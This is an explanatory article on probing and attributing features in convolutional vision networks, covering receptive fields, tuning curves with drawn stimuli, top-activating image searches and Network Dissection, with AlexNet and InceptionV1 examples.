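# Probing and attributing features in convolutional vision networks

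## Units, channels and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a set of scores, one for each category of object in its training data, by passing the pixel values through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic over a million or so labelled photographs until the scores mostly agree with the labels. Reading these numbers reveals almost nothing about how the network classifies images, so researchers study its intermediate responses, much as physiologists study single neurons in the brain. Probing means presenting many stimuli and recording which ones drive a response, while attribution means working out which parts of a single image produced a response.

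### Convolution, rectification and pooling

A three-by-three filter in which every row is −1, 0, 1 is a crude detector of vertical edges with the bright side on the right. Applying it to a three-by-three patch of a greyscale image means multiplying each pixel by the filter number in the same position and adding the nine products. If the patch is dark (0) in its first two columns and bright (1) in the third, each row contributes 1 and the total is 3. A uniformly bright patch gives 0 because the negative and positive terms cancel, and an edge that goes from bright to dark, left to right, gives −3.

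Convolution repeats the same calculation across the image. Suppose the image contains a vertical bright bar three pixels wide, so that every row reads 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0. Sliding a 3×3 filter with rows of −1 0 1 across it one pixel at a time produces 0, 3, 3, 0, −3, −3 in every row of the output. This grid of outputs is called a channel, or feature map. A unit is one channel at one position, so it has a single value for any given image. For a colour image, the filter also has a depth of three, with one slice each for red, green and blue. In later layers, it has one slice for each channel of the layer below. Training also sets a bias for each filter, which is a constant added to all its outputs.

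Every unit in a channel uses the same filter, an arrangement called weight sharing, which greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first layer, Conv1, has 96 filters, each measuring 11 × 11 pixels by three colours and repeated over a 55 × 55 grid. The layer therefore has 290,400 units but fewer than 35,000 weights; it would need about 105 million if each unit had its own filter. Weight sharing also reduces the number of units that investigators need to test. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) counted over 1.5 million units in AlexNet, treating each step within a layer separately, but only 22,096 that were not shifted copies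 of one another. In the convolutional layers, they tested only the unit at the centre of each channel.

After the convolution, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The row above becomes 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. A blank patch and an edge of the wrong polarity, which gave 0 and −3 before the ReLU, now both give 0. Anyone who reports a unit's response therefore has to choose whether to read it before or after the ReLU. Pospisil and colleagues read the values before it, so they could list the photographs that most suppressed a unit as well as those that most excited it. The values after it are more useful for studying what a unit contributes to the rest of the network, because later layers receive only those values.

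Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel. With windows three entries wide, the row 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 shrinks to 3, 0. If the bar moves one pixel to the left, the rectified row becomes 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, which still pools to 3, 0. If it instead moves one pixel to the right from its original position, the result is 3, 3. Pooling therefore gives some tolerance to position, but how much depends on where the windows fall. AlexNet uses 3 × 3 windows spaced two entries apart, so neighbouring windows overlap.

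The lower part of AlexNet has five convolutional layers, along with ReLU, pooling and some rescaling between channels. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below and a unit's position no longer has any meaning. The last of these layers outputs the 1,000 class scores.

### How receptive fields grow

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. For a unit in Conv1, this is the 11 × 11 patch under its filter. In higher layers, it depends on the layers beneath. If units in one layer have receptive fields *r* pixels wide, spaced *j* image pixels apart, a unit that takes input from *k* adjacent units in a row has a receptive field *r* + (*k* − 1)*j* pixels wide. Conv1 applies its filters every four pixels, so a pooling window three units wide covers 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. Pooling keeps every second position,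 which doubles the spacing to eight pixels, so a Conv2 filter five units wide covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The same calculation gives the remaining rows of the table, using the filter sizes and strides in the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* from Dive into Deep Learning.

| Stage of AlexNet | Window | Spacing of units (image pixels) | Receptive field (image pixels) |
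|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 11 × 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Conv2 | 5 × 5 | 8 | 51 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3 | 16 | 67 |
| Conv3 | 3 × 3 | 16 | 99 |
| Conv4 | 3 × 3 | 16 | 131 |
| Conv5 | 3 × 3 | 16 | 163 |

The input image is 227 pixels wide, so the receptive field of a Conv5 unit in the middle of its channel covers most of it. These widths are upper limits. A pixel inside the receptive field can affect the unit, but the calculation does not show how strongly. The widths also constrain experiments. A shape 32 pixels across, the size Pospisil and colleagues chose, fits comfortably inside every receptive field from Conv2 upwards but is too large for those of Conv1.

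Four networks recur in this research, usually trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet is the oldest and shallowest. VGG-19 (2014), from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, has sixteen convolutional layers with small 3 × 3 filters, arranged in five groups, so "conv3_1" means the first layer of the third group. InceptionV1 (2014), Google's network, also called GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their channels into one layer. ResNet-50 (2015), from Microsoft, has fifty layers and "skip connections" that add the input of a block of layers to its output, so signals can bypass the filters in between.

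### Unit, channel, layer or direction

Papers in this field use "neuron" loosely, sometimes for a unit and sometimes for a whole channel, and the difference can determine what an experiment is able to find. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. A channel has a copy of the same detector at every position, so its total activation barely changes when a pattern moves. A search for an image that activates the whole channel therefore produces one filled with repetitions of the pattern, whether or not any single unit's response stays the same when the pattern shifts. Only a test of one unit can show whether that unit's response depends on the pattern's position.

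At the other extreme, neuroscientists often study a whole layer, because they want to know whether it carries the same information as a region of the brain. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) reviews a 2014 experiment in which researchers predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex from weighted sums of a network's units. The last layer best predicted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, and the layer before it best predicted those in V4, an intermediate one. Such a match doesn't show what any single unit detects, because the same information could be distributed across a layer's units in many ways.

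A direction is an object of study between the unit and the layer. If a layer has *N* channels, and we average each channel over all its positions, an image becomes a list of *N* numbers, or a point in an *N*-dimensional activation space. Each channel is one axis of that space. Any other direction *u* mixes channels, and its response to an image *x* is the sum of *f*ᵢ(*x*)*u*ᵢ over all *N* channels, where *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the average activation of channel *i*. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used this approach because some channels are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated kinds of image, and a suitable mixture might respond to just one kind. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, they found directions whose top images resembled one another more closely than the top images of single channels did.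 However, averaging each channel discards position before the analysis begins, as a search over a whole channel does.

### Selectivity and invariance

A unit's selectivity describes which stimuli raise its response. Its invariance is the range of changes to a stimulus that leave the response nearly the same. The standard illustration of both comes from physiology. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 single cells in lightly anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen.

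Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field is divided into side-by-side regions with straight boundaries, where light raises the firing rate in some regions and lowers it in others. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict the response to a new shape from a map of these regions. For many of these cells, the best stationary stimulus was a narrow slit of light that just covered the central strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees, or moving it sideways onto a flanking region, usually greatly reduced or abolished the response. The three-by-three filter above has the same layout, with one column that suppresses and one that excites.

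The other 70 cells, called complex cells, were as selective for orientation but much less selective for position. One responded to a slit anywhere in its field if the slit had the right orientation, and another responded to a vertical edge anywhere across about 16 degrees of the visual field. Small round spots often had no effect on complex cells or produced mixed responses throughout the field, so Hubel and Wiesel could not map them in the usual way and instead tried many shapes to find effective stimuli. The count of simple cells is somewhat uncertain because they studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli, without a full map. They acknowledged that some of these might have shown complex properties on further study.

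Cadena and colleagues describe a simple cell in network terms as roughly a linear filter followed by a threshold such as ReLU. The filter is a Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades out towards its edges. A complex cell responds most strongly to stripes of a certain width and orientation, whatever their phase, meaning where the light and dark bars fall within the receptive field. The classic "energy model" achieves this phase invariance by summing the squared outputs of two Gabor filters offset by a quarter of a cycle. For stripes of strength *A* and phase φ, the outputs are *A* cos φ and *A* sin φ, so the sum is *A*² for every φ. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed that a complex cell pools several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. A simulated cell of that kind responds slightly more to some phases than to others, though in Cadena and colleagues'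 simulation its response never fell below 80% of its maximum.

Max pooling does much the same job as that last model, but convolution itself guarantees only that when a pattern moves, the responses in the channel move with it. A *different* unit then responds, and each unit may be as selective for position as a simple cell. To test whether the architecture alone makes units invariant, Pospisil and colleagues compared the trained AlexNet with a copy that had random weights. They measured whether a unit's preferences among a set of shapes stayed the same as the shapes moved across its receptive field. In the fully connected layers of the untrained copy, hardly any unit reached the score of a typical unit in the trained network. Cadena and colleagues compared VGG-19 with a random-weight copy in a different way and also found the trained units far more invariant. Since the architectures were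 identical, training must supply much of the invariance, and investigators have to measure it unit by unit.

### From single neurons to single units

The history of the subject starts in 1958, when Hubel and Wiesel showed cortical cells the small light and dark spots that had worked well on the retina, and the cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of that research, the breakthrough came when a cell they had been recording for hours suddenly fired as they slid a black dot into the instrument. The later papers used oriented slits and edges instead of spots.

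Lindsay traces the history from there to convolutional networks. In 1980 Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a model that alternates layers of "S-cells", which apply the same grid of weights at every location, with "C-cells", which pool S-cells of one type from different positions. In 1989 a small convolutional network classified handwritten digits. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. After that, many people wanted to know what such networks had learned.

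In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compared their work to the study of single neurons, but they used an optimiser to search for images. Starting from random pixels, it adjusted the image step by step to raise one unit's activation. Their networks were not convolutional, and the images were handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural scenes. Most runs from nine random starts ended in roughly the same pattern, and they concluded that a unit's response tends to have one dominant peak, which "provides a good characterization of what the unit does". That inference is shaky, because their own runs stopped agreeing on patches of 20 × 20 pixels rather than 12 × 12. Agreement would not settle the matter either. When Cadena and colleagues ran the same kind of search on their simulated complex cell, four of six runs arrived at the same image,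 although the cell responded strongly at every phase.

Zeiler and Fergus had raised this objection earlier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), writing that the optimal image gives no information about a unit's invariances. For each channel, they showed the nine photographs from a large set that activated it most strongly, instead of a single best image. Beside each photograph, they showed the activation projected back to the pixels that had produced it.

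In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out two techniques for studying class scores. To find what a score responds to in general, they synthesised an image that raises it and is "not specific to any particular image" in the data. To find what in a given photograph caused the response, they computed a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. The same two questions can be asked about any unit in the network.

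What a unit responds to in general can't be deduced from what caused its response to a particular image, or vice versa. For example, a unit might respond to any striped surface, while the cause of its response to one photograph is a zebra's flank. But evidence about one can help identify the other. In an example from Zeiler and Fergus, nine photographs that strongly activated a fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass in the background of each. Determining whether the channel would respond as well to fur or gravel would still require new stimuli chosen to test this.

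## Probing a unit with drawn stimuli

Drawings make it easier than photographs do to test what a unit responds to, because two drawings can differ in a single property, such as the angle of a line, whereas two photographs of grass also differ in lighting, colour and background. Physiologists have relied on such stimuli to study neurons since Hubel and Wiesel used slits of light. Units are easier to test than neurons because a unit's response to a given stimulus is always exactly the same, and an investigator can present thousands of stimuli in one session.

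### Designing the test

The choice of stimulus family limits what a test can find. White shapes on a black background, however many there are, cannot reveal that a unit responds to red. For orientation, the usual choice is a grating, a field of parallel stripes that shade smoothly from dark to light. *IRIS* (2026), a framework for studying orientation selectivity in vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches), uses gratings that fade out towards the edges. The brightness at each point, relative to the background, is

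*c* cos(2π*fx* + φ) × exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2σ²)

where *x* is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes and *y* is the distance along them. An experimenter can change the contrast *c*, the spatial frequency *f* (how closely the stripes are packed), the phase φ, the width σ or the orientation, and leave the rest alone.

The stimulus should fit inside the receptive field with some room to move. A 32-pixel shape in the 51-pixel receptive field of an AlexNet Conv2 unit leaves 19 pixels to spare. Size also affects the response directly. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, showed AlexNet pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car at many scales and found the two sizes at which each unit's response fell to half its peak. The larger size was most often only about twice the smaller, so a test at a single size can easily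 miss the peak. The order of a unit's responses to different shapes often changes less with size. For many units in the network's second-to-last layer, the order for six shapes was similar whether the shapes were small, medium or large.

The investigator also has to choose the contrast and background of the stimuli. Pospisil and colleagues drew their shapes in the brightest white on black, and found that dimmer shapes produced much the same responses because AlexNet rescales its activations between layers. They did not try black shapes on white, which they assumed would have revealed more units that respond to dark forms. A blank background also produces a response, because of the biases in each layer, so an investigator should record that response first and measure responses to the shapes relative to it.

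With these settings fixed, the experimenter varies one property and plots the responses as a tuning curve. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) does this with network models of neurons in the mouse visual cortex, starting from a grid of gratings that vary in orientation, phase and spatial frequency. Averaging over phase and spatial frequency gives a curve for orientation. At the orientation with the highest response, averaging over phase gives a curve for spatial frequency. With orientation and spatial frequency both at their best values, plotting the response against phase gives a third curve. A separate test with gratings of different contrasts gives a fourth. The phase curve can distinguish a unit that responds only when a bright stripe is in the centre from one that responds at every phase, even if their averaged orientation curves are the same.

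The steps between stimuli must be small enough to catch narrow peaks in a unit's response. A test with eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, could miss one. When Tripp rotated pictures of everyday objects, most of the units he plotted from AlexNet's second-last layer had several peaks, whereas neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex typically have one. *Beyond topography* (2025) used a wedge at 36 positions around a circle and sorted units by how many times their response rose and fell in one full turn. One cycle indicates a single best direction, while two indicate that the response repeats after half a turn, as it would for a bar whose ends are interchangeable.

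The experimenter then repeats the test at other positions and runs two controls. Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how often similar tuning arises from the architecture alone. Shuffling a unit's responses across the stimuli shows how well the proposed description fits by chance.

### Simple shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil and colleagues applied nearly all of this to AlexNet. They used 51 closed shapes from Pasupathy and Connor's 2001 study of neurons in area V4 of macaque monkeys. They showed each shape at up to eight rotations, leaving out duplicates, for a total of 362 stimuli. The monkey experiments had suggested that many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left.

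The angular position and curvature (APC) model turns this idea into a formula. It describes a shape as a list of points along its boundary. Each point has a curvature *c*, from −1 for a sharp concavity to +1 for a sharp convexity, and an angle *a* around the shape's centre. If *C* and *A* are the curvature and angle to which the unit responds most, and *s* and *t* are its tolerances for each, the match at one point is

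exp(−(*c* − *C*)²/2*s*²) × exp(−(*a* − *A*)²/2*t*²)

The predicted response to the shape is the largest match among its boundary points, multiplied by a scaling constant.

For the unit Conv2-113, the best fit had *C* = 1.0, *s* = 0.39, *A* = 135° and *t* = 23°, which describes a sharp point at the upper left. A shape with exactly that point has a match of 1. Moving the point 45° around the outline reduces the match to about 0.15. A gentle bulge of curvature 0.3 at the correct angle gives about 0.2. A shape with both the displaced point and the bulge also gets about 0.2, because the model takes the larger value instead of adding the two.

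To fit each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried all 65,536 combinations of 16 values for each of the four parameters and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's 362 responses. For the best units, the correlation *r* was about 0.78, so the fit explained roughly 60% of the variation in their responses. These units included Conv2-113 and FC7-3591, a unit in the second-to-last layer that responded most to shapes with a concavity near the top. The best V4 neuron scored higher than any unit in AlexNet, but the network's scores covered most of the range found in V4.

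In the shuffled control, 99% of units had a correlation below 0.07, while 99% of the original correlations were above it, so the model isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. In the untrained network, about 14% of units still scored above 0.5, but none reached the top of the trained network's range. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that training made a unit selective for outlines, whereas one close to 0.78 is hard to explain by architecture alone.

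Neither control can establish that curvature itself drives the unit, because any property correlated with curvature in these 362 shapes could produce an equally good fit. The model may also be too simple for V4. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells*, dropped the assumption of a single preferred curvature and position, and found that V4 neurons combine signals from several parts of a shape, some excitatory and some inhibitory. A formula that takes the best-matching point cannot represent inhibition. They proposed new shapes from which an experimenter could remove one part without changing the curvature of the others.

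### A good fit for the wrong reason

Conv2-113 shows how a unit can fit the curvature model without detecting the curvature of objects. Pospisil and colleagues searched 50,000 photographs and found that lines at one orientation drove the unit most strongly, while texture running roughly at right angles to those lines suppressed it most. The shapes that excited it had long contours leading to a point at the upper left, which could supply those lines, whereas shapes with a broad bulge or hollow in the same place could not. In this set of shapes, a sharp point at the upper left was therefore a good proxy for a line at the right orientation. Testing the unit with isolated lines, or with a patch of parallel lines with no outline around it, would have shown whether it was responding to the point or to the lines.

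Pospisil and colleagues moved the whole set of shapes across the receptive field in two-pixel steps and correlated the unit's responses at each position with those at the centre. With the shapes 13 pixels to the left, Conv2-113 still responded at 87% of its maximum overall strength, but the correlation was close to zero, so it was responding to a largely unrelated selection of shapes. A plot of response strength alone would have made the unit look tolerant of position.

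One number summarises how consistent each unit's responses are across positions. It is the sum of the covariances between responses at every pair of positions, divided by the sum of the products of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the pattern of responses across shapes stays the same everywhere and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Unlike a plain average of correlations, it gives little weight to positions where the unit barely responds. Conv2-113 scored 0.70 and FC7-3591 scored 0.89. The Conv2-113 score is high partly because it includes only positions where every shape lies wholly inside the receptive field. In Conv2, the spare 19 pixels allow a shift of only nine or ten pixels either way, so the score leaves out the 13-pixel shift at which the correlation had vanished. Only Conv5 and the fully connected layers had typical scores near or above those of V4 neurons.

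The photographs matched the curvature model better in the network's middle layers. For example, Conv3-156 responded most to the lower borders of light-coloured objects, often dogs' paws. So the same fitted formula can describe an outline detector in one layer and a line detector in another.

### Units that the shapes fail to drive

Pospisil and colleagues did not fit curves to many units, because 13% of units gave no response to any of the 362 shapes and another 7% responded to only one shape at one rotation. Such units were especially common after the ReLU step. A unit that responded to none of the shapes may still respond strongly to a texture or colour that the white shapes lack.

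They excluded units whose response sparseness fell outside the range of V4 neurons, keeping those with a kurtosis between 2.9 and 42. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each response's distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It is about 3 for a bell curve and rises as a few large responses stand out from many small ones. A unit that responds to one shape out of 362 has a kurtosis of about 360. A unit that responds equally to several shapes and not at all to the rest must respond to at least nine to get below 42. The exclusion was reasonable for a comparison with V4, and such units also gave meaningless fits. But as a result, the published distributions of scores describe only the units that simple shapes can drive.

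Even the units that most resembled V4 neurons usually responded more to photographs than to shapes. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten most V4-like units in each layer and divided each unit's largest response to a photograph by its largest response to a shape. The ratio averaged about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, between 4 and 5 in the first two fully connected layers, and more than 8 in the last layer, which contains the class scores. Only two of these units, both in Conv4, responded more to a shape than to any photograph, and in both cases the shape was the large white circle.

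Part of the gap arises because the search covers many more photographic patches than drawings. A Conv2 channel applies its filter at 27 × 27 positions, so 50,000 photographs supply more than 36 million patches, compared with 362 drawings. But units in the fully connected layers give only one response per photograph, and photographs have their greatest advantage in those layers, so the rise with depth must have another cause. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that deep units respond to several properties at once, such as shape, texture and colour, of which the drawings contain only shape.

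Varying one more property of the drawings can considerably change what we conclude about a unit. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019), Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet the same 362 shapes at seven levels of blur (2,534 stimuli). Every sharp shape suppressed the unit Conv2-118, so someone testing only sharp shapes would have concluded that shapes only suppress it. But every shape excited it at intermediate levels of blur, and in photographs it responded most to out-of-focus regions.

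Another unit, Conv2-164, responded most to the blurriest shapes, but only because they left it close to zero while every other shape pushed it below zero. Photographs showed that it responded to a boundary between a bright greenish region and a dark reddish one, which the grey drawings could not contain. Entezari and Bair also found units that respond to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. They judged from photographs that about 36 of the 256 units in Conv2 were mainly of this type, but their strictest test with drawings had identified only one of them. Blurring a whole shape raises the response in one half of such a unit's receptive field and lowers it in the other, so the effects can cancel.

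*Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) tries to avoid the bias of using a single family of stimuli by showing both shapes and textures to network models of V4 neurons. It compares the average response to each family and how much responses vary within each, which measures selectivity separately from overall response strength.

### Drawn curves in InceptionV1

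A set of shapes designed for monkey neurons is a broad first test, but researchers who already have a specific guess about a unit can use a much narrower set of drawings. In 2020, researchers studying InceptionV1 suspected that ten channels in layer mixed3b detected curves, each at a different orientation. They drew arcs of varying orientation and radius and expressed each response in standard deviations above the average response to the photographs.

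The strongest responses were 24 standard deviations above that average. The responses to photographs have a long tail, so this is less improbable than it would be under a bell curve, but a bare arc still excited a unit far more than a typical photograph did. Colour and filling made little difference. Tightly curved arcs excited a unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as expected, because a tight arc contains many edge directions and a complete circle contains all of them.

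The units also responded somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so they might respond to anything with an edge at the right orientation, as Conv2-113 did. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner excited a unit when either line ran along the direction of the unit's best arc, and most strongly when the whole corner was closest to that arc. They then rounded the corner in stages until it became a smooth curve, and the peak response rose at every stage. An edge at the right orientation therefore explains part of the response, but the curvature adds to it.

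In the same drawings, changes in orientation or radius too small to notice could alter a unit's response by several standard deviations. Fitting a smooth tuning curve to widely spaced measurements can hide these jumps. So can averaging neighbouring measurements, which Tripp did to make his curves easier to read.

To compare many units at once, the group used a radial tuning curve. Direction from the centre gives the orientation of the drawn arc and distance gives the response, so a unit selective for one orientation appears as a petal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this plot to features of a vision transformer. For each angle, it plots the largest activation found anywhere in the images with that angle, whatever their curvature. This makes the plot easy to read, but a unit that responds to only one curvature can look the same as one that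 responds to all of them. A petal can also suggest the wrong feature. One channel in mixed4a, the next layer of InceptionV1, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, but its plot had two unexplained extra peaks. Photographs showed that the channel responded to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

The tuning curves of the mixed3b curve channels left several orientations uncovered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used the same kind of drawn arcs to test features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Some of these features closely matched the known curve channels, while others responded to curves at the missing orientations. Gorton presented these as examples from an early investigation, without a systematic count, but they suggest that a layer may represent orientations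 that none of its individual channels covers.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that even these separate features divide up something continuous. They trained a model that describes activations with small groups of directions instead of single ones. When they swept drawn curves through every orientation, one group stayed active throughout, and its activations traced a closed loop. They interpret each curve channel as a slice of this loop. Components that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the loop's variation.

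The components alone are not enough to decide the matter, because a ring of separate detectors with evenly spaced, identical petals would also produce a closed loop with several such components. The experiment does establish that a single group can cover orientations that would otherwise need many features. In either case, a tuning curve accurately shows how one channel responds, but not whether it makes sense to study that channel on its own.

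### Simplified objects and clutter

Physiologists sometimes work in the opposite direction, starting with a picture that excites a neuron and removing detail until only the necessary features remain. Keiji Tanaka and colleagues did this in the inferotemporal cortex, where one neuron responded as strongly to one striped ball on top of another as it did to a sketch of a striped cat. The experimenters had chosen each simplification by hand, so Tripp could not repeat the procedure exactly. Instead, he tested AlexNet and VGG-16 on twelve of the published pairs of complex and simplified pictures.

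For each complex picture, he selected the units whose response to it was at or near their maximum across a set of 68 pictures. In many cases, a substantial fraction of these units responded at least as strongly to the simplified version. Simplified versions of the other pictures were less effective, so the units were not simply responding to any plain drawing. In every layer he tested, few units that responded strongly to a person in a lab coat responded as strongly to the simplified version, a black circle above a white one. The simplifications came from experiments on monkeys, so a failure may mean only that a different simplification would have worked for the network.

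Isolated drawings also leave out whatever else is in a photograph. Tripp covered parts of drawn outlines with black squares and found that network units' responses fell much more than those of monkey neurons. With half the picture covered, VGG-16 units barely distinguished shapes. But the outlines were also black, and drawing them in red reduced the effect, so some of it came from squares that looked like parts of the shape.

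To test clutter, he showed four objects above the centre and four below it, first singly and then in all 16 pairs. If one object alone produces a response of 4 and another produces 2, an inferotemporal neuron typically responds to the pair at about the average, 3. Responses of AlexNet and VGG-16 units varied widely, but most fell between the average and the sum, here between 3 and 6. Two objects that each excite a unit weakly can therefore produce a fairly strong response together, which tuning curves for isolated objects don't show. *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain* extended the comparison to human brain scans and five networks trained on ImageNet photographs, plus a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to emphasise shape over texture. It again found a difference between brain and network.

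## Finding the real images that activate a unit

Searching a large collection of photographs can suggest what a unit responds to even when no drawing excites it.

### Ranking and sampling

The investigator runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the chosen channel's activation at every position, and crops each image to the receptive field of the unit that responded. For an AlexNet Conv2 unit, the crop is 51 pixels wide and covers about 5% of the photograph. Without cropping, a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects an object outside its receptive field. Keeping only one crop per photograph prevents a single striped shirt from filling the list with near-copies.

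The crops can then be ranked by activation, but a crop may rank high partly because it has high contrast. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) searches 1.2 million photographs using network models of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. To control for contrast, it first rescales every image to the same overall pixel strength within the receptive field. It also collects the images that suppress each neuron most, as Pospisil and colleagues did for AlexNet.

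The top nine or fifteen crops are a common summary of a unit, but they show only its strongest responses. A random sample contains few strong responses. If a unit is active for one crop in ten, 800 random crops will include about 80 that activate it, nearly all of them weakly. A better method is to divide the range of activations into bands and draw the same number of crops from each. Any average over this sample must then weight each band by the fraction of the dataset's crops that fall in it.

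### Curves and clocks

In the study that tested InceptionV1's curve channels with drawn arcs, one of them, channel 379 of layer mixed3b (3b:379), was also tested on photographs. It is active in about 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and its positive activations become exponentially rarer as their values increase.

A curve detector's strongest activations come from crops containing curves at its preferred orientation, and weak ones come from curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Most crops with activations near zero contain straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative activations come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This suppression is evidence that the unit is selective for orientation, because curves at other angles would not suppress a unit that responded to any curved edge.

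3b:379 seems to detect curves rather than clocks, though a reader who saw only the top images could conclude otherwise, because many of them show clocks. The lower bands contain many curves that don't belong to clocks. The drawings are more direct evidence, because a bare arc excites the channel strongly.

One of the researchers then sampled a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units and, without seeing their activations, sorted the more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve. The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation, with curves dominating the highest bands. But strong activations are so rare that, after weighting by how often each activation level occurs, most of the images he classed as curves activated the channel weakly or not at all.

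To find which images contribute most to the channel's average output, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. A kind of crop that appears once in 1,000 and produces an activation of 600 contributes 0.6 to the average, as does one that appears 30 times in 1,000 and produces an activation of 20. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's expected activation.

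The other 45% is harder to interpret. The researchers attributed it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. Attribution images, which show the earlier channels responsible for a response, revealed faint curves in many of the crops that the labeller had not classed as curves. But he had looked at so many curves that he had begun to see afterimages of them, and could no longer tell whether the faint ones were real. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but it depends on one person's labels and on attribution, which can itself mislead. The photographs alone do not rule out that the channel also responds, more weakly, to something other than curves.

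### Network Dissection

AlexNet has 1,376 convolutional channels, too many to sort by hand in this way. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison using Broden, a collection of images in which people had already marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts. These include objects, parts of objects, scenes and materials, as well as 47 textures and 11 colours. The procedure has five steps:

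1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between its values.
4. Mark every pixel above the threshold. These pixels form the channel's mask.
5. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the mask and the labelled region by the number in either, adding up each count over the whole dataset first. The channel gets the label with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04.

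The score is called intersection over union (IoU). If a channel's mask covers 200 pixels, the regions labelled "grass" cover 300, and 50 pixels are in both, the union is 200 + 300 − 50 = 450 and the IoU is 50/450, or about 0.11. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the channel counts as a grass detector even though three-quarters of its mask lies outside the grass. Two masks of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their pixels.

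The cut-off can also be too strict. A mask covers roughly 0.5% of the dataset, so a channel that responded only to a concept covering a quarter of all pixels could score at most about 0.02. This may be a problem for common colours, since every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors in every network but left the networks in the same order.

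MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed the method, lists the results for all 96 channels of AlexNet's Conv1. Only 13 passed, with five labelled "veined", three "red", and one each "frilly", "yellow", "purple", "blue" and "sky". The colour labels are believable for such an early layer. "Veined" is more doubtful, even though one of those channels scored 0.11, because a Conv1 unit's receptive field is only 11 pixels wide. A "veined" channel probably responds to a thin line at one orientation, which is common in pictures of veined surfaces. Broden has no label for a thin line at 45 degrees, so the closest texture gets the highest score.

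For most of the other channels, the best match was a texture such as "chequered", "striped", "zigzagged" or "lacelike", usually with a score of 0.01 to 0.03. Broden's texture labels cover whole images, but a unit selective for vertical edges would respond only along certain stripes in certain striped images, so the low scores do not show that these channels lack a clear preference. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a channel matching a concept absent from Broden will score poorly.

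They also asked people to judge the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw the 15 strongest image patches for a channel and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), gives the results by type of concept, for channels that people had found interpretable:

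| Channels | Network Dissection's labels judged descriptive | Human labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1, all | 37% | 82% |
| Conv1, textures | 26% | 68% |
| Conv5, all | 71% | 91% |
| Conv5, textures | 39% | 96% |

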